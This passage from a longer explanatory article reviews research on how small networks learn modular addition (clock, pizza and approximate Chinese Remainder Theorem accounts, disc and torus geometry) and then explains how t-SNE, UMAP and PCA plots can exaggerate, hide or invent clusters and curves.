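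Nanda and colleagues used the same tools to follow the mechanism through training. It grew gradually from about pass 1,400 to pass 9,400, while accuracy on new pairs barely changed. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as the network lost what it had memorised. They attribute this to weight decay, which pushes weights towards smaller values during training.

This is strong evidence that the network uses periodic features, but the ablations are less informative about how it combines them. The pizza's extra factor averages $2/\pi$, or about 0.64, over all pairs, so a pizza's logits contain a large clock component. In one ablation, the researchers kept only the parts of each neuron's output that depended on $a + b$ at the key frequencies. The loss fell by 77%, which they took as evidence that the network uses the trigonometric identities. But the same edit should also help a pizza, because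 it removes the factor that weakens some pairs. The clock formula would explain only about 81% of the variance in a perfect pizza's logits, so the 95% fit favours clock-like logits, but it doesn't show how the network produces them.

### Other groups, and a warning about t-SNE

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the explanation to other groups. A group is, roughly, a set with a reversible rule for combining any two members into a third. The paper's main example was the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where the order of combination matters. Each rearrangement can be assigned a matrix so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined rearrangement. In this explanation, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix for each candidate answer. For modular addition the matrices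 are rotations, so the clock is a special case of this method.

The network trained on rearrangements seemed to do this with two families of matrices. Erasing the products of the more important family from the network's neurons raised the loss from 0.000002 to 7.55, while erasing the neurons' information about $a$ alone or $b$ alone did not affect the loss.

When Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks from different seeds, however, the networks differed in which families they used and how many. Only two of the six available families had appeared in the first network. They concluded that reverse-engineering a single network is not enough, even when other networks share its training data and architecture.

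In their appendix, Chughtai and colleagues also urge caution about t-SNE. Earlier researchers had applied it to the output weights of networks trained on the same 120 rearrangements and found clusters that matched subgroups, smaller groups inside the larger one. Chughtai and colleagues found no such clusters in the output weights with t-SNE, although PCA did separate the weights into two clusters. In the input embeddings, t-SNE showed clear clusters that matched the cosets of a 12-member subgroup. But the subgroup changed from run to run, and because t-SNE is random, they wrote that it was hard to say whether the pattern meant anything.

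*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) reports that Stander and co-workers later analysed networks trained under identical conditions and found mechanisms based on cosets, which undercut the matrix explanation.

### Two circuits for one task

The clock algorithm requires multiplication, which attention can perform because an attention weight depends on the input and multiplies the vector it passes on. Zhong and colleagues therefore compared a standard transformer with one whose attention weights were constant. In both, the embeddings formed circles when plotted along pairs of principal components, so the plots could not show whether the networks worked differently.

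The main metric, distance irrelevance, measures how much of the variation in the correct answer's logit across all input pairs remains among pairs with the same gap. In the pizza formula that logit depends on the gap, so a network using the formula should score low. The constant-attention network scored 0.17 and the standard one 0.85. A second metric, gradient symmetricity, tests whether small changes to the two embeddings affect a logit in the same way, as they should in a pizza network. The constant-attention network scored 99% and the standard one 33%.

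Zhong and colleagues also isolated single circles in the constant-attention network and compared its logits with both formulas. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variance. The clock formula explained about 75%, close to the 81% expected from the overlap between the two formulas alone. They concluded that the standard network used the clock algorithm and the constant-attention network used the pizza algorithm. They then trained more networks with gradually increasing levels of attention. The networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks needed more attention to switch.

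This became a well-known argument against universality, the hypothesis that similar networks trained on similar data arrive at similar mechanisms. The evidence was good but incomplete. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the angle-doubling step by listing the neuron layer's outputs for every input, but did not explain how the neurons produced them.

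Only 34% of the successful one-layer networks met a strict standard for circular embeddings. Others had embeddings that lay along a line or traced looping curves like Lissajous figures. Such figures appear when the axes of a plot carry different frequencies, so some of these embeddings may still have been periodic.

### An approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

McCracken and colleagues looked at what enters each neuron, before the ReLU. In the first layer of nearly every network they trained, whether "clock", "pizza" or a plain network without attention, a simple formula fitted well:

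$$\cos(\theta_a + \phi_L) + \cos(\theta_b + \phi_R).$$

The phases $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$ set which values of $a$ and $b$ activate the neuron most. The formula contains no product of $a$ and $b$, whereas Nanda and colleagues had needed products to fit the neurons' outputs. Both fits can be right, because applying a ReLU to a sum creates products. In this explanation, most of the multiplication happens in the ReLU rather than in attention. McCracken and colleagues could replace first-layer neurons with their fitted formulas and keep perfect test accuracy over a wide range of training settings.

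They then described the whole network as carrying out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem says that if $n$ is a product of numbers with no common factor, the remainders after dividing by each of them identify a number below $n$. For $n = 12$, these numbers can be 3 and 4. The sum 10 + 3 leaves remainder 1 when divided by either, and the only number from 0 to 11 that does the same is 1. A circle with $f = 4$ gives the remainder after dividing by 3, and a circle with $f = 3$ gives the remainder after dividing by 4.

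A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors for the network to use. But a neuron with frequency $f = 17$ responds similarly to numbers that are close together on its circle, where neighbours differ by 7. If it responds strongly to 20, it also responds to 13 and 27, and somewhat less to 6 and 34. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. One set leaves several candidates for the answer, and the overlap between sets from different frequencies narrows them down.

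Their main theorem gives a sufficient number of frequencies. Suppose the logits are a plain sum of $m$ clock formulas with frequencies chosen at random. The correct logit then leads every other by more than $\delta m$, with probability at least $\rho$, if

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}.$$

With $\rho = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.1$, five frequencies suffice for $n = 59$ and nine for $n = 5{,}900$. The number needed grows like $\log n$, and the number found in trained networks closely followed a logarithmic curve. The theorem does not account for the pizza algorithm's weak pairs, so for pizza-like networks the observed growth is better evidence of logarithmic scaling than the proof.

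Using a few frequencies is more efficient than using all $n/2$, but plain networks with one hidden layer and no learned embedding learn every frequency, which gives the correct answer the largest possible lead. Adding a learned embedding or another layer reduces the number to a handful. McCracken and colleagues found this change but could not explain it.

How much the comparison with the Chinese Remainder Theorem adds is debatable. The researchers had expected networks to learn the exact theorem when $n$ has factors, but the networks often learned one frequency that matched a factor alongside others that didn't, so the researchers widened the definition of a coset. They acknowledge in an appendix that every sinusoidal neuron satisfies the theorem linking neurons to approximate cosets, so saying that neurons respond to approximate cosets adds little to saying that they are periodic. The results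 for $n = 66$ support the comparison better, because all the architectures they tried favoured frequencies that give exact cosets, though the task didn't require this.

### Disc and torus

Five of the same researchers were among those who returned to the clock and pizza networks in December 2025. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, collected all the first-layer neurons with the same frequency and studied what entered them as a group. What they expected to find depends on the phases. If each neuron has equal phases for $a$ and $b$, its formula becomes

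$$(\cos\theta_a+\cos\theta_b)\cos\phi - (\sin\theta_a+\sin\theta_b)\sin\phi.$$

Every neuron in the group then receives a different mixture of the same two numbers, the coordinates of $E_a + E_b$, so a group of 200 neurons varies in only two dimensions. The points for all pairs $(a, b)$ fill a disc, the pizza. If the two phases vary independently, the neurons mix four numbers, $\cos\theta_a$, $\sin\theta_a$, $\cos\theta_b$ and $\sin\theta_b$. The points then form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with one circle for $a$ and one for $b$. A true clock would put the points on a single circle before they reach the neurons.

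The phases also determine the logits. Let each neuron's weight to candidate $c$ be $\cos(\theta_c + \phi_L + \phi_R)$, which is the natural choice for picking out the sum. Averaging over many neurons with evenly spread phases gives

$$\text{equal phases:}\quad \frac{2}{3\pi}\left|\cos\frac{\theta_a-\theta_b}{2}\right|\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b-\theta_c),$$
$$\text{independent phases:}\quad \frac{4}{3\pi^2}\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b-\theta_c).$$

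The first result is the pizza's formula and the second is the clock's, and the same kind of neuron produced both. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that, if the phases are independent, the probability of a correct answer tends to 1 as the number of neurons grows. A network can therefore have a clock's logits without multiplying anything before its ReLUs, so the mechanism cannot be identified from the logits alone.

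Moisescu-Pareja et al. downloaded the two networks that Zhong et al. had published as examples of a clock and a pizza, and ran PCA on one frequency group from each. In both, the first two components explained more than 99% of the variance, and the points formed nearly identical discs. A plain network that adds the embeddings before its first neurons gave the same result. A network that receives the two embeddings side by side gave a torus, with each of the first four components explaining about 25% of the variance.

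A pattern in four networks could be a coincidence, so they also examined 703 trained networks (703 of each architecture, according to the appendix). For each neuron, they recorded the input pair $(a, b)$ that activated it most. They renumbered the inputs so that neurons with different frequencies could be compared. After renumbering, a neuron with equal phases responds most when $a = b$. The recorded pairs clustered along that diagonal in the standard and constant-attention transformers but spread widely in the side-by-side network.

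The maximum mean discrepancy between two distributions is zero when they are identical. It was about 0.03 between the two transformers' distributions, and 0.17 to 0.20 between either transformer's distribution and the side-by-side network's.

A method from topology that counts holes also found mostly discs in the first layer of the transformers. The tests covered networks with one to three layers, with 100 seeds of each. The method sometimes produced an artefact, a disc in the logits where the researchers expected a ring. In every case they checked by hand, it had missed a small hole.

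### Why the verdict changed

Zhong and colleagues had also trained many networks, so the number of runs doesn't fully explain the disagreement. They sorted those networks using two measures of the output, both of which respond to the phases as well as to the mechanism. As a network's phases diverge, its score moves towards a clock's, even if it never multiplies before the ReLU. A single neuron is little help either, because one with equal phases could belong to a disc or a torus. The difference between two dimensions and four exists only for a group of neurons. Measuring groups therefore separated the candidate mechanisms, and repeating the measurement over many seeds showed which value was typical.

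The phrase "the same algorithm" in Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' abstract is still stronger than their data support. The small difference between the two transformers is statistically significant. Gradient symmetricity still separates them fairly well, though not in every case. Some neurons in the standard transformer also receive a term in $a + b$, so its attention performs a little of the multiplication that the clock account requires. Both transformers also differ clearly from the plain network that only adds embeddings, according to Zhong and colleagues' measures.

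The torus is a bigger exception. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count it as part of the same family because flattening it in the right way gives the disc. But flattening sends every opposite pair to the centre, a weakness that a network with a torus doesn't have.

### Periodic features after 2025

Every revision of the explanation has kept the periodic features. Networks place numbers on circles at a few frequencies, most neurons specialise in one frequency, and deleting the important frequencies ruins the answers. Newer work has found similar features in different settings. *Assign and Add* (2026) describes a model trained on a compositional arithmetic task. The input to one of its neurons matches the theoretical wave at frequency 11 almost perfectly. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) examines a model that receives pictures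 of two numbers and generates a picture of their sum. Its attention layer contains separate waves for the two numbers, and its feed-forward layer contains products of those waves.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces a network's particular set of frequencies to its random starting weights, which would explain why the set varies between seeds. This explanation has limits, since *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a single ReLU neuron trained alone need not settle on one frequency.

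The account of how networks combine the waves has been much less stable. In the first version, attention multiplied them. In the second, it did so only in some networks, and now the ReLU appears to do most of the combining in all of them. Direct replies to the two 2025 papers are hard to find, and because those papers share most of their authors, the second isn't an independent check on the first. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still summarises the learned algorithm as trigonometric identities, which remains correct as a description of what the network computes.

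## Checking clusters seen in t-SNE and UMAP plots

Chughtai and colleagues saw clear clusters in a t-SNE plot of their networks' embeddings but could not say whether the pattern meant anything. They were right to be cautious, because t-SNE keeps only part of the information in the distances between points. A dataset with strongly separated clusters and one with hardly any separation can therefore produce identical plots.

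### How t-SNE and UMAP place points

t-SNE, which van der Maaten and Hinton introduced in 2008, takes $n$ vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and returns $n$ points $y_1, \dots, y_n$ in the plane. It begins by converting distances into affinities. The affinity of $x_j$ for a given $x_i$ is

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\|x_i-x_k\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}.$$

For each $i$ these add up to 1. They fall with distance at a rate that depends on the width $\sigma_i$. Users do not set the widths themselves. They choose a perplexity, usually between 5 and 50, which is roughly the number of neighbours that count for each point. t-SNE then adjusts each $\sigma_i$ until

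$$2^{H_i} = \text{perplexity}, \qquad H_i = -\sum_j p_{j|i}\log_2 p_{j|i}.$$

If $k$ neighbours share the affinity equally, $2^{H_i}$ equals $k$. Points in sparse regions get larger widths than points in dense regions, so the plot largely loses differences in density. t-SNE then averages $p_{j|i}$ and $p_{i|j}$ and divides by $n$, giving $p_{ij} = (p_{j|i}+p_{i|j})/2n$.

For the points in the plane it uses a different formula. Each pair gets a weight $w_{ij}$, and dividing this by the total of all the weights gives the affinity $q_{ij}$:

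$$w_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2}, \qquad q_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij}}{\text{sum of all weights}}.$$

The weight has a heavy tail, meaning it falls slowly at large distances. A plane has much less room than a high-dimensional space, and the heavy tail lets points that are moderately far apart in the data be very far apart in the plot.

Finally, t-SNE looks for the layout that minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly the $q_{ij}$ match the $p_{ij}$:

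$$D = \sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i} p_{ij}\,\big(\log p_{ij} - \log q_{ij}\big).$$

Placing close neighbours far apart increases the divergence a lot, while placing distant points close together increases it only a little. t-SNE reduces the divergence by gradient descent, moving every point slightly in each round. Most programs multiply all the $p_{ij}$ by a constant, often 12, for the first few hundred rounds. This "early exaggeration" pulls neighbours into tight clumps that can still move around each other.

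UMAP works similarly to t-SNE. It links each point to its nearest neighbours (15 by default) in a weighted graph, then arranges the points in the plane to reproduce those weights, minimising a cross-entropy instead of the divergence above. A second setting controls how tightly points can pack together. According to *Calibrating dimension reduction hyperparameters in the presence of noise*, the two methods differ most in their default starting layouts and perform similarly when given the same one.

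### The same plot from strong and weak clusters

Write $d_{ij}$ for the distance between $x_i$ and $x_j$, and suppose somebody adds a constant $C$ to every squared distance. The affinities become

$$\frac{e^{-(d_{ij}^2+C)/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-(d_{ik}^2+C)/2\sigma_i^2}} = \frac{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\,e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}} = p_{j|i}.$$

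The extra factor cancels for any width, so the old widths still give the chosen perplexity and the affinities don't change. The rest of the algorithm uses only the affinities, so it draws the same plot from the same starting layout.

We can always construct data with these larger distances by giving each vector a new coordinate of its own, equal to $\sqrt{C/2}$ for that vector and zero for all the others. Any two vectors then differ in two of the new coordinates, which adds $C/2 + C/2 = C$ to their squared distance.

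Take 100 points in two clusters of 50, with a squared distance of 1 between points in the same cluster and 4 between points in different clusters. The silhouette score of a point is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

where $a$ is its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. Here $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, so every point scores 0.5. Adding 100 to the squared distances gives 101 and 104. Now $a = 10.05$ and $b = 10.20$, and the score falls to about 0.015.

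| | Original | After adding 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance within a cluster | 1 | 101 |
| Squared distance between clusters | 4 | 104 |
| Silhouette score | 0.5 | 0.015 |
| Distance from a point to its cluster's centre | 0.70 | 7.03 |
| Distance between the two centres | 1.74 | 2.24 |
| Nearest 49 neighbours from the same cluster | 49 | 49 |

At a perplexity of 60, each point in both datasets has 19 times as much affinity for a member of its own cluster as for a member of the other cluster. A plot can match these affinities perfectly by collapsing each cluster to a single dot and placing the two dots $\sqrt{18}$, or about 4.2, units apart, because $1/(1+18) = 1/19$. This plot has a silhouette score of 1, and it is the best possible plot for both the original data and the data with a silhouette score of 0.015.

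The anchor claim would fail for the second dataset, because its points lie 7.03 from their own centre while the centres are only 2.24 apart.

In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma prove this in general. For any dataset divided into clusters, and any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, there is an "impostor" dataset whose silhouette score is $\varepsilon$ times the original's but which has exactly the same possible final t-SNE layouts at every perplexity. They built an impostor of a real dataset of 2,638 blood cells. The two t-SNE plots were nearly indistinguishable, although the impostor's clusters were far less separated. The added constant can affect UMAP's layouts, but UMAP also gave similar-looking plots for the real cells and the impostor.

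The impostors still have some structure. Adding a constant doesn't change the ranking of neighbours, and in the worked example every point's 49 nearest neighbours still belong to its own cluster. The plot correctly shows which points belong together, but it can't be used to judge how far apart the groups are.

The most extreme impostors also need nearly as many dimensions as points, so a layer with 64 neurons can't hold thousands of vectors at almost equal distances. Squared distances between vectors drawn from a round Gaussian distribution typically vary by about 18% in 64 dimensions but only about 2% in 4,096. So the problem is likely to be worse for language models than for the toy model.

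### Small changes, missed clusters and hidden outliers

When all the distances between points are nearly equal, the plot depends on the small differences that remain. Bergam and colleagues prove that data with squared distances arbitrarily close to 1 can yield every final layout t-SNE can produce. They show strikingly different plots of 200 points whose squared distances differ by about 1% at most. They chose these small differences deliberately, so the result doesn't show what usually happens.

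Li and Mossel (2026) prove in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* that if the distances are exactly equal, the best layout puts every point in the same place. In practice, a low perplexity narrows the kernel widths and magnifies small differences in distance. Li and Mossel also plotted 1,000 points from two opposite caps of a 20-dimensional sphere. t-SNE separated the caps correctly, but the positions of points within each cap had almost no relation to their original positions. A plot can therefore show the right number of groups and still show false structure within them.

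t-SNE can also miss clusters. Bergam and colleagues took 400 points from two Gaussian clouds in 2,000 dimensions, which t-SNE separated easily, and added a single "poison" point at the overall average. The clusters disappeared from the plot. If each coordinate has a variance of 1, two points from the same cloud have a squared distance of about 4,000, while each lies only a little over 2,000 from the average. The new point becomes almost everyone's nearest neighbour and takes much of the affinity that used to connect cluster members. A PCA plot of the same data hardly changed.

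A similar attack worked on the vectors that RoBERTa, a language model, produced for 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics. Adding 220 carefully placed points could halve the plot's silhouette score. UMAP was less sensitive to a single poison point, though several could change the shape of its clusters considerably.

Outliers cause the opposite problem, because t-SNE draws them too close to everything else. Even a very remote point has affinities that add up to 1, so t-SNE always tries to place some other points near it. Bergam and colleagues prove that, for large datasets, the gap between one point and all the others in a final layout can't exceed about 3.3 times the width of the rest (or 3.3 units, if the rest are less than one unit wide). In practice they seldom saw a ratio above 0.2. In a sample of 5,050 financial transactions, t-SNE mixed the 50 fraudulent ones in with the rest, while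 PCA kept most of them apart. UMAP tended to put outliers deep inside clusters.

A t-SNE plot can make unusual inputs to a neural network seem to belong to an established group. In *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024) took an image classifier trained on ten kinds of object and gave it photographs of textures as well. In the t-SNE plot of the classifier's internal vectors, some textures landed inside the compact clusters for deer, trucks and cars. In the original space, these vectors had features of both the textures and the familiar objects, so a researcher who saw only the plot would have been far too confident that they belonged in those clusters.

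### Why well-separated clusters still appear

These results seem to conflict with earlier theorems favouring t-SNE. In *Clustering with t-SNE, Provably*, Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) proved that the points of a cluster contract exponentially fast during early exaggeration, down to a size that depends on how well clustered the data are. They argued that two clusters were extremely unlikely to contract to the same place from a random start, though this was possible in principle. In *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018) proved that the clusters stay apart. With high probability, every point ends up at least twice as far from any point outside its cluster as from any point in it.

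The two sets of theorems don't conflict, because they concern opposite inferences. Arora and colleagues start from clustered data and prove that the plot will show the clusters. A researcher who has only the plot must reason back to the data, and the impostors show that the strength of the clustering can't be inferred from the plot.

Arora and colleagues' definition of "well-separated" allows a tiny gap between clusters if the distances within clusters are very uniform. Suppose every cluster has the same typical squared distance $b$ between its members. The definition requires all squared distances within a cluster to be at least $b/(1+\gamma)$, at least 51% of each point's squared distances to the rest of its cluster to be at most $b$, and all squared distances between clusters to be at least $(1+\gamma\log n)\,b$. More uniform distances within clusters allow a smaller $\gamma$, and so a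 smaller gap. In the example with 101 and 104, $\gamma = 0.006$ is enough, because $1 + 0.006 \times \log 100$ is about 1.028 and 104/101 is about 1.030. A dataset with a silhouette of 0.015 can therefore meet the theorem's condition, because the condition depends on the size of the gap relative to the variation in distances, while the silhouette measures the gap relative to the distances themselves.

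The guarantee applies only to the layout at the end of early exaggeration, and only for large datasets and an exaggeration factor that grows with the number of points. Programs normally use a fixed factor and then continue without exaggeration. In Li and Mossel's experiments, the layout changed considerably during that later phase.

Ignoring an added constant can still be useful, because independent noise in many dimensions adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, and t-SNE in effect removes it. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) defend t-SNE and UMAP on related grounds in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, a reply to Chari and Pachter's argument that such plots of cell data are as arbitrary as forcing the points into the shape of an elephant. Lause and colleagues agreed that the plots distort distances, but found that over 90% of a cell's neighbours in the plot were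 of its own type, compared with under 62% for PCA and for the elephant. Fewer than 40% of a cell's original neighbours were preserved.

Lause and colleagues also found that cell types had much higher silhouette scores in the plots than in the original space, which they see as a sign that high-dimensional distances are a poor guide to real classes. This is a fair objection to using the silhouette alone, since a low score in the full space doesn't prove that the groups are imaginary. But a low score still counts against a claim about anchors, because that claim is partly about distances. They recommend the plots for forming hypotheses and say that any finding needs validation in the high-dimensional data.

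### Starting layouts, perplexity and repeated runs

Gradient descent can end in different layouts depending on where the points start. Linderman and Steinerberger give an example in which a default run of t-SNE tangles a straight line, because the random start put parts of the line in the wrong order and the points could not get past each other later. Kobak and Berens (2019), in *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics*, found that the arrangement of whole clusters often depends strongly on the random seed. Starting from a PCA layout preserves more of the large-scale structure. With a random start, two of the toy model's six groups may be next to each other only by chance.

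The perplexity setting affects how many clusters appear in a t-SNE plot. Liu and colleagues ran t-SNE on 500 points from two overlapping clouds that were already two-dimensional. At a perplexity of 5, the plot broke into many small false clusters. At 50, most of these disappeared, but the two clouds looked more separate than they were. To see why, they moved an extra point in a straight line from the centre of one cloud to the centre of the other. Between 47% and 48% of the way along, its best position in the plot jumped from one cluster to the other. Points in the overlap have no stable position between the clusters, so the plot doesn't show how uncertain their membership is.

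There is no single correct perplexity. Kobak and Berens suggest about 1% of the sample size for large sets of cells, while Arora and colleagues suggest roughly the size of the clusters one expects to see. For 3,000 inputs in six equal groups, these rules give 30 and 500. Liu and colleagues calculate how sensitive each plotted point is to a tiny change in its input, and recommend raising the perplexity until the highest sensitivities stop falling quickly. They warn that raising it much further can merge real clusters.

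t-SNE and UMAP can also break up continuous structure. *EmbedOR* (2025) reports that t-SNE, and especially UMAP, split a continuous path of developing human brain cells into fragments. The curve on which Claude 3.5 Haiku represents character counts could likewise look like separate groups in such a plot. *Out-of-Distribution Detection via Channelwise Feature Aggregation in Neural Network-Based Receivers* (2025) applied UMAP to one layer of a neural network that decodes radio signals and found 1,176 clusters with no clear physical meaning. Clustering without UMAP gave 139 clusters that were easier to interpret, but left more samples unassigned.

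Repeating the plot with other seeds catches some of these problems but not all. Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, ran UMAP up to 1,000 times on each of 31 datasets with its default settings. On one dataset made of circles, the number of visible clusters changed from run to run. On a three-dimensional Gaussian cloud, the plots were almost identical, but they all showed dense and sparse patches that the underlying distribution doesn't have, because UMAP had consistently fitted the noise in that sample. Changing the data slightly is a better test than changing only the seed. Adding 1 to 5% noise reduced the false patches without much effect on the overall quality of the plots.

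*A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) found that t-SNE generally preserved neighbourhoods better than UMAP, but that changes to the data affected both, so switching methods doesn't solve the problem either.

### Checking the six groups

For the toy model, the most important step is to measure the separation in all 64 dimensions. The researcher should compute the silhouette score on the original activation vectors, and also the share of each vector's nearest neighbours that belong to its own group. High values of both are evidence of tight, distinct clusters. The 101 and 104 example gives a low silhouette score but a high neighbour share, so the groups are real but too spread out to support a claim about anchors.

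The group labels should come from the task or from clustering the 64-dimensional vectors directly, not from the plot. t-SNE is designed to keep neighbours together, so groups outlined by eye on its plot will tend to have a high neighbour share even if the divisions between them are arbitrary.

Running PCA before t-SNE, as *Spatial Induction Heads* did, doesn't remove the need for this measurement. The added constant no longer cancels exactly after PCA, but Bergam and colleagues could still produce similar plots from data with very different silhouette scores. PCA also has its own artefacts.

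The researcher should then redraw the plot at several perplexities, including 1% of the sample size and the expected group size, using both PCA and random initialisation. It also helps to repeat the plot several times with a random tenth of the inputs left out or a little noise added. If the six groups become four or eleven under reasonable settings, there is no reason to prefer six over the other counts.

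The last check needs matched data without clusters. A simple null model is a single Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as the network's activation vectors. The researcher draws as many vectors from it as there were inputs and processes them in the same way. If the sampled vectors also form separate groups, the groups in the original plot are not evidence of clustering. If the sampled vectors form one group while the real vectors form six, t-SNE probably did not create the six groups, although it may have exaggerated the gaps between them.

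The same comparison helps to interpret the silhouette score. A clustering algorithm set to find six groups will return six from any data, and those groups will usually score above zero, so a significance test has to repeat the clustering on the null data too. A silhouette of 0.30 for the network's vectors would be strong evidence of separation if the Gaussian vectors scored 0.05, but very weak if they scored 0.28.

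## Checking shapes seen in PCA plots and chosen projections

PCA has its own artefacts, although a PCA plot can seem safer than a t-SNE plot because PCA has no random start or perplexity setting and doesn't bend the data. It can produce arcs, waves and loops from any data in which points close together in some order, such as time, have similar vectors. Researchers can also search for a better-looking plane than the one PCA gives, and with enough dimensions that search can produce any picture.

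### Why ordered data produce waves

Once it has subtracted the average vector, PCA needs only the dot products between the vectors, $G_{ij} = x_i \cdot x_j$. It finds lists of numbers $u$ that $G$ merely rescales:

$$\sum_j G_{ij}u_j = \lambda u_i.$$

The list with the largest $\lambda$ gives the horizontal positions in the plot, and the list with the next largest $\lambda$ gives the vertical ones. Each $\lambda$ is proportional to the variance along its component.

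Suppose the points have a repeating order, like the hours of the day, and the similarity of two points depends only on their separation. Then $G_{ij} = g(i-j)$, with $g(d) = g(-d)$. For a wave $u_j = \cos\omega j$ that fits a whole number of times into the cycle,

$$\sum_j g(i-j)\cos\omega j = \sum_d g(d)\cos\omega(i-d) = \cos\omega i\,\sum_d g(d)\cos\omega d.$$

The last step expands the cosine, and the sine terms cancel because $g$ is the same in both directions. The final sum doesn't depend on $i$, so $G$ only rescales the wave, as PCA requires of a component. The matching sine wave has the same $\lambda$, and plotting a sine against a cosine makes a circle. When similarity falls off smoothly with separation, the slowest waves usually have the largest $\lambda$, so this circle appears in the plot of the first two components.

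Most orders have two ends. Let positions run from 0 to 1, and let the squared distance between two points equal their separation, $\|x_s - x_t\|^2 = |s-t|$. A component $f(s)$ then has an average of zero and satisfies

$$\lambda f(s) = -\tfrac12\int_0^1 |s-t|\,f(t)\,dt + \text{constant}.$$

Differentiating once shows that the slope of $f$ is zero at both ends, and differentiating twice gives $\lambda f'' = -f$. The only solutions are

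$$f_k(s) = \cos(\pi k s), \qquad \lambda_k = \frac{1}{\pi^2k^2}, \qquad k = 1, 2, 3, \dots$$

The $\lambda_k$ add up to 1/6 because $1 + \frac14 + \frac19 + \dots = \pi^2/6$, so component $k$ has a share $6/(\pi^2k^2)$ of the variance.

| Component | Waves from start to end | Share of variance | Shape when plotted against the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ½ | 60.8% | |
| 2 | 1 | 15.2% | parabola |
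| 3 | 1½ | 6.8% | S-shaped curve |
| 4 | 2 | 3.8% | W-shaped curve |

The parabola is exact, since $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$. Yet in data of this kind, each step goes off at right angles to all the earlier ones rather than bending around anything.

### Horseshoes in voting records

Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, analysed votes in the US House of Representatives in 2005. They took the 401 members who had voted on at least 90% of the roll calls and measured how often each pair disagreed over 669 votes. They used multidimensional scaling, a method related to PCA that starts from a table of distances. The three-dimensional plot showed two clear horseshoes, one for each party, and PCA on the votes themselves gave a similar picture.

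Their explanation needs only a left–right order. Members of one party are evenly spaced along a line, and each bill has a random cut-point that separates supporters from opponents. Two members disagree whenever a cut-point falls between them, so their number of disagreements is proportional to how far apart they are on the line. If a yes counts as ½ and a no as −½, the number of disagreements is also the squared distance between their voting records, which is the case worked out above.

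Diaconis and colleagues used a version of the distance that levels off for members who are far apart. Their first two components are close to $\sin 3.67(s-\tfrac12)$ and $\cos 6.39(s-\tfrac12)$, nearly the same half wave and full wave. Because 3.67 is a little more than $\pi$, the first component reaches its extremes just before each end of the order and then turns back, which bends the arc into a horseshoe. The most extreme members in the real data also sit slightly towards the centre.

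The order along the horseshoe was largely genuine. It mostly agreed with a campaign group's ratings of how liberal each member was, though it separated some Republicans who had the same rating. For example, Mary Bono and Gil Gutknecht had each taken the liberal side on three of the group's 20 chosen votes, but never on the same one, and they ranked 248th and 373rd along the horseshoe.

The curve gives no information beyond the order of the points. Suppose a researcher plots a language model's vectors for the years 1900 to 2000 and gets an arc. The second component will separate the middle years from the early and late ones. This isn't evidence that the model has a concept of "mid-century", because any gradual change from one year to the next could produce the same plot.

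### Phantom oscillations

Neuroscientists have met the same problem in recordings of brain activity. Shinn (2023), in "Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis", showed that PCA produces oscillating components from signals that are merely smooth in time or space, or that arrive at varying times. Each data point in these analyses is usually a whole recording, so the oscillations appear in the components' weights on successive moments. Dyer and Kording (2023) comment on Shinn's paper in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*.

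In the case of varying times, suppose a signal $z$ repeats and every shift $\tau$ is equally likely. The average of $z(s+\tau)\,z(t+\tau)$ over all shifts then depends only on $s-t$, so by the calculation above the components must be waves, whatever $z$ looks like. Konstantin (2012) showed this in a blog post, using a jagged signal of 50 random levels, each held for five steps. PCA on 1,000 randomly shifted copies returned smooth sine waves.

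Small shifts are enough to create a loop. An appendix to *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (2016) considers neurons that all respond with the same bump-shaped signal $z(t)$, each with its own strength $a_i$ and a small time shift $\tau_i$:

$$y_i(t) = a_i z(t+\tau_i) \approx a_i z(t) + a_i\tau_i z'(t).$$

Without the shifts there would be one component, shaped like $z$. The shifts add a second, shaped like the slope of $z$, written $z'$. This slope is positive as the bump rises, zero at its peak and negative as it falls, so plotting $z'$ against $z$ traces a closed loop. In recordings from a memory task, the second and third components closely resembled the first and second derivatives of the leading one. According to the paper, they are probably artefacts of pooling neurons recorded in different sessions.

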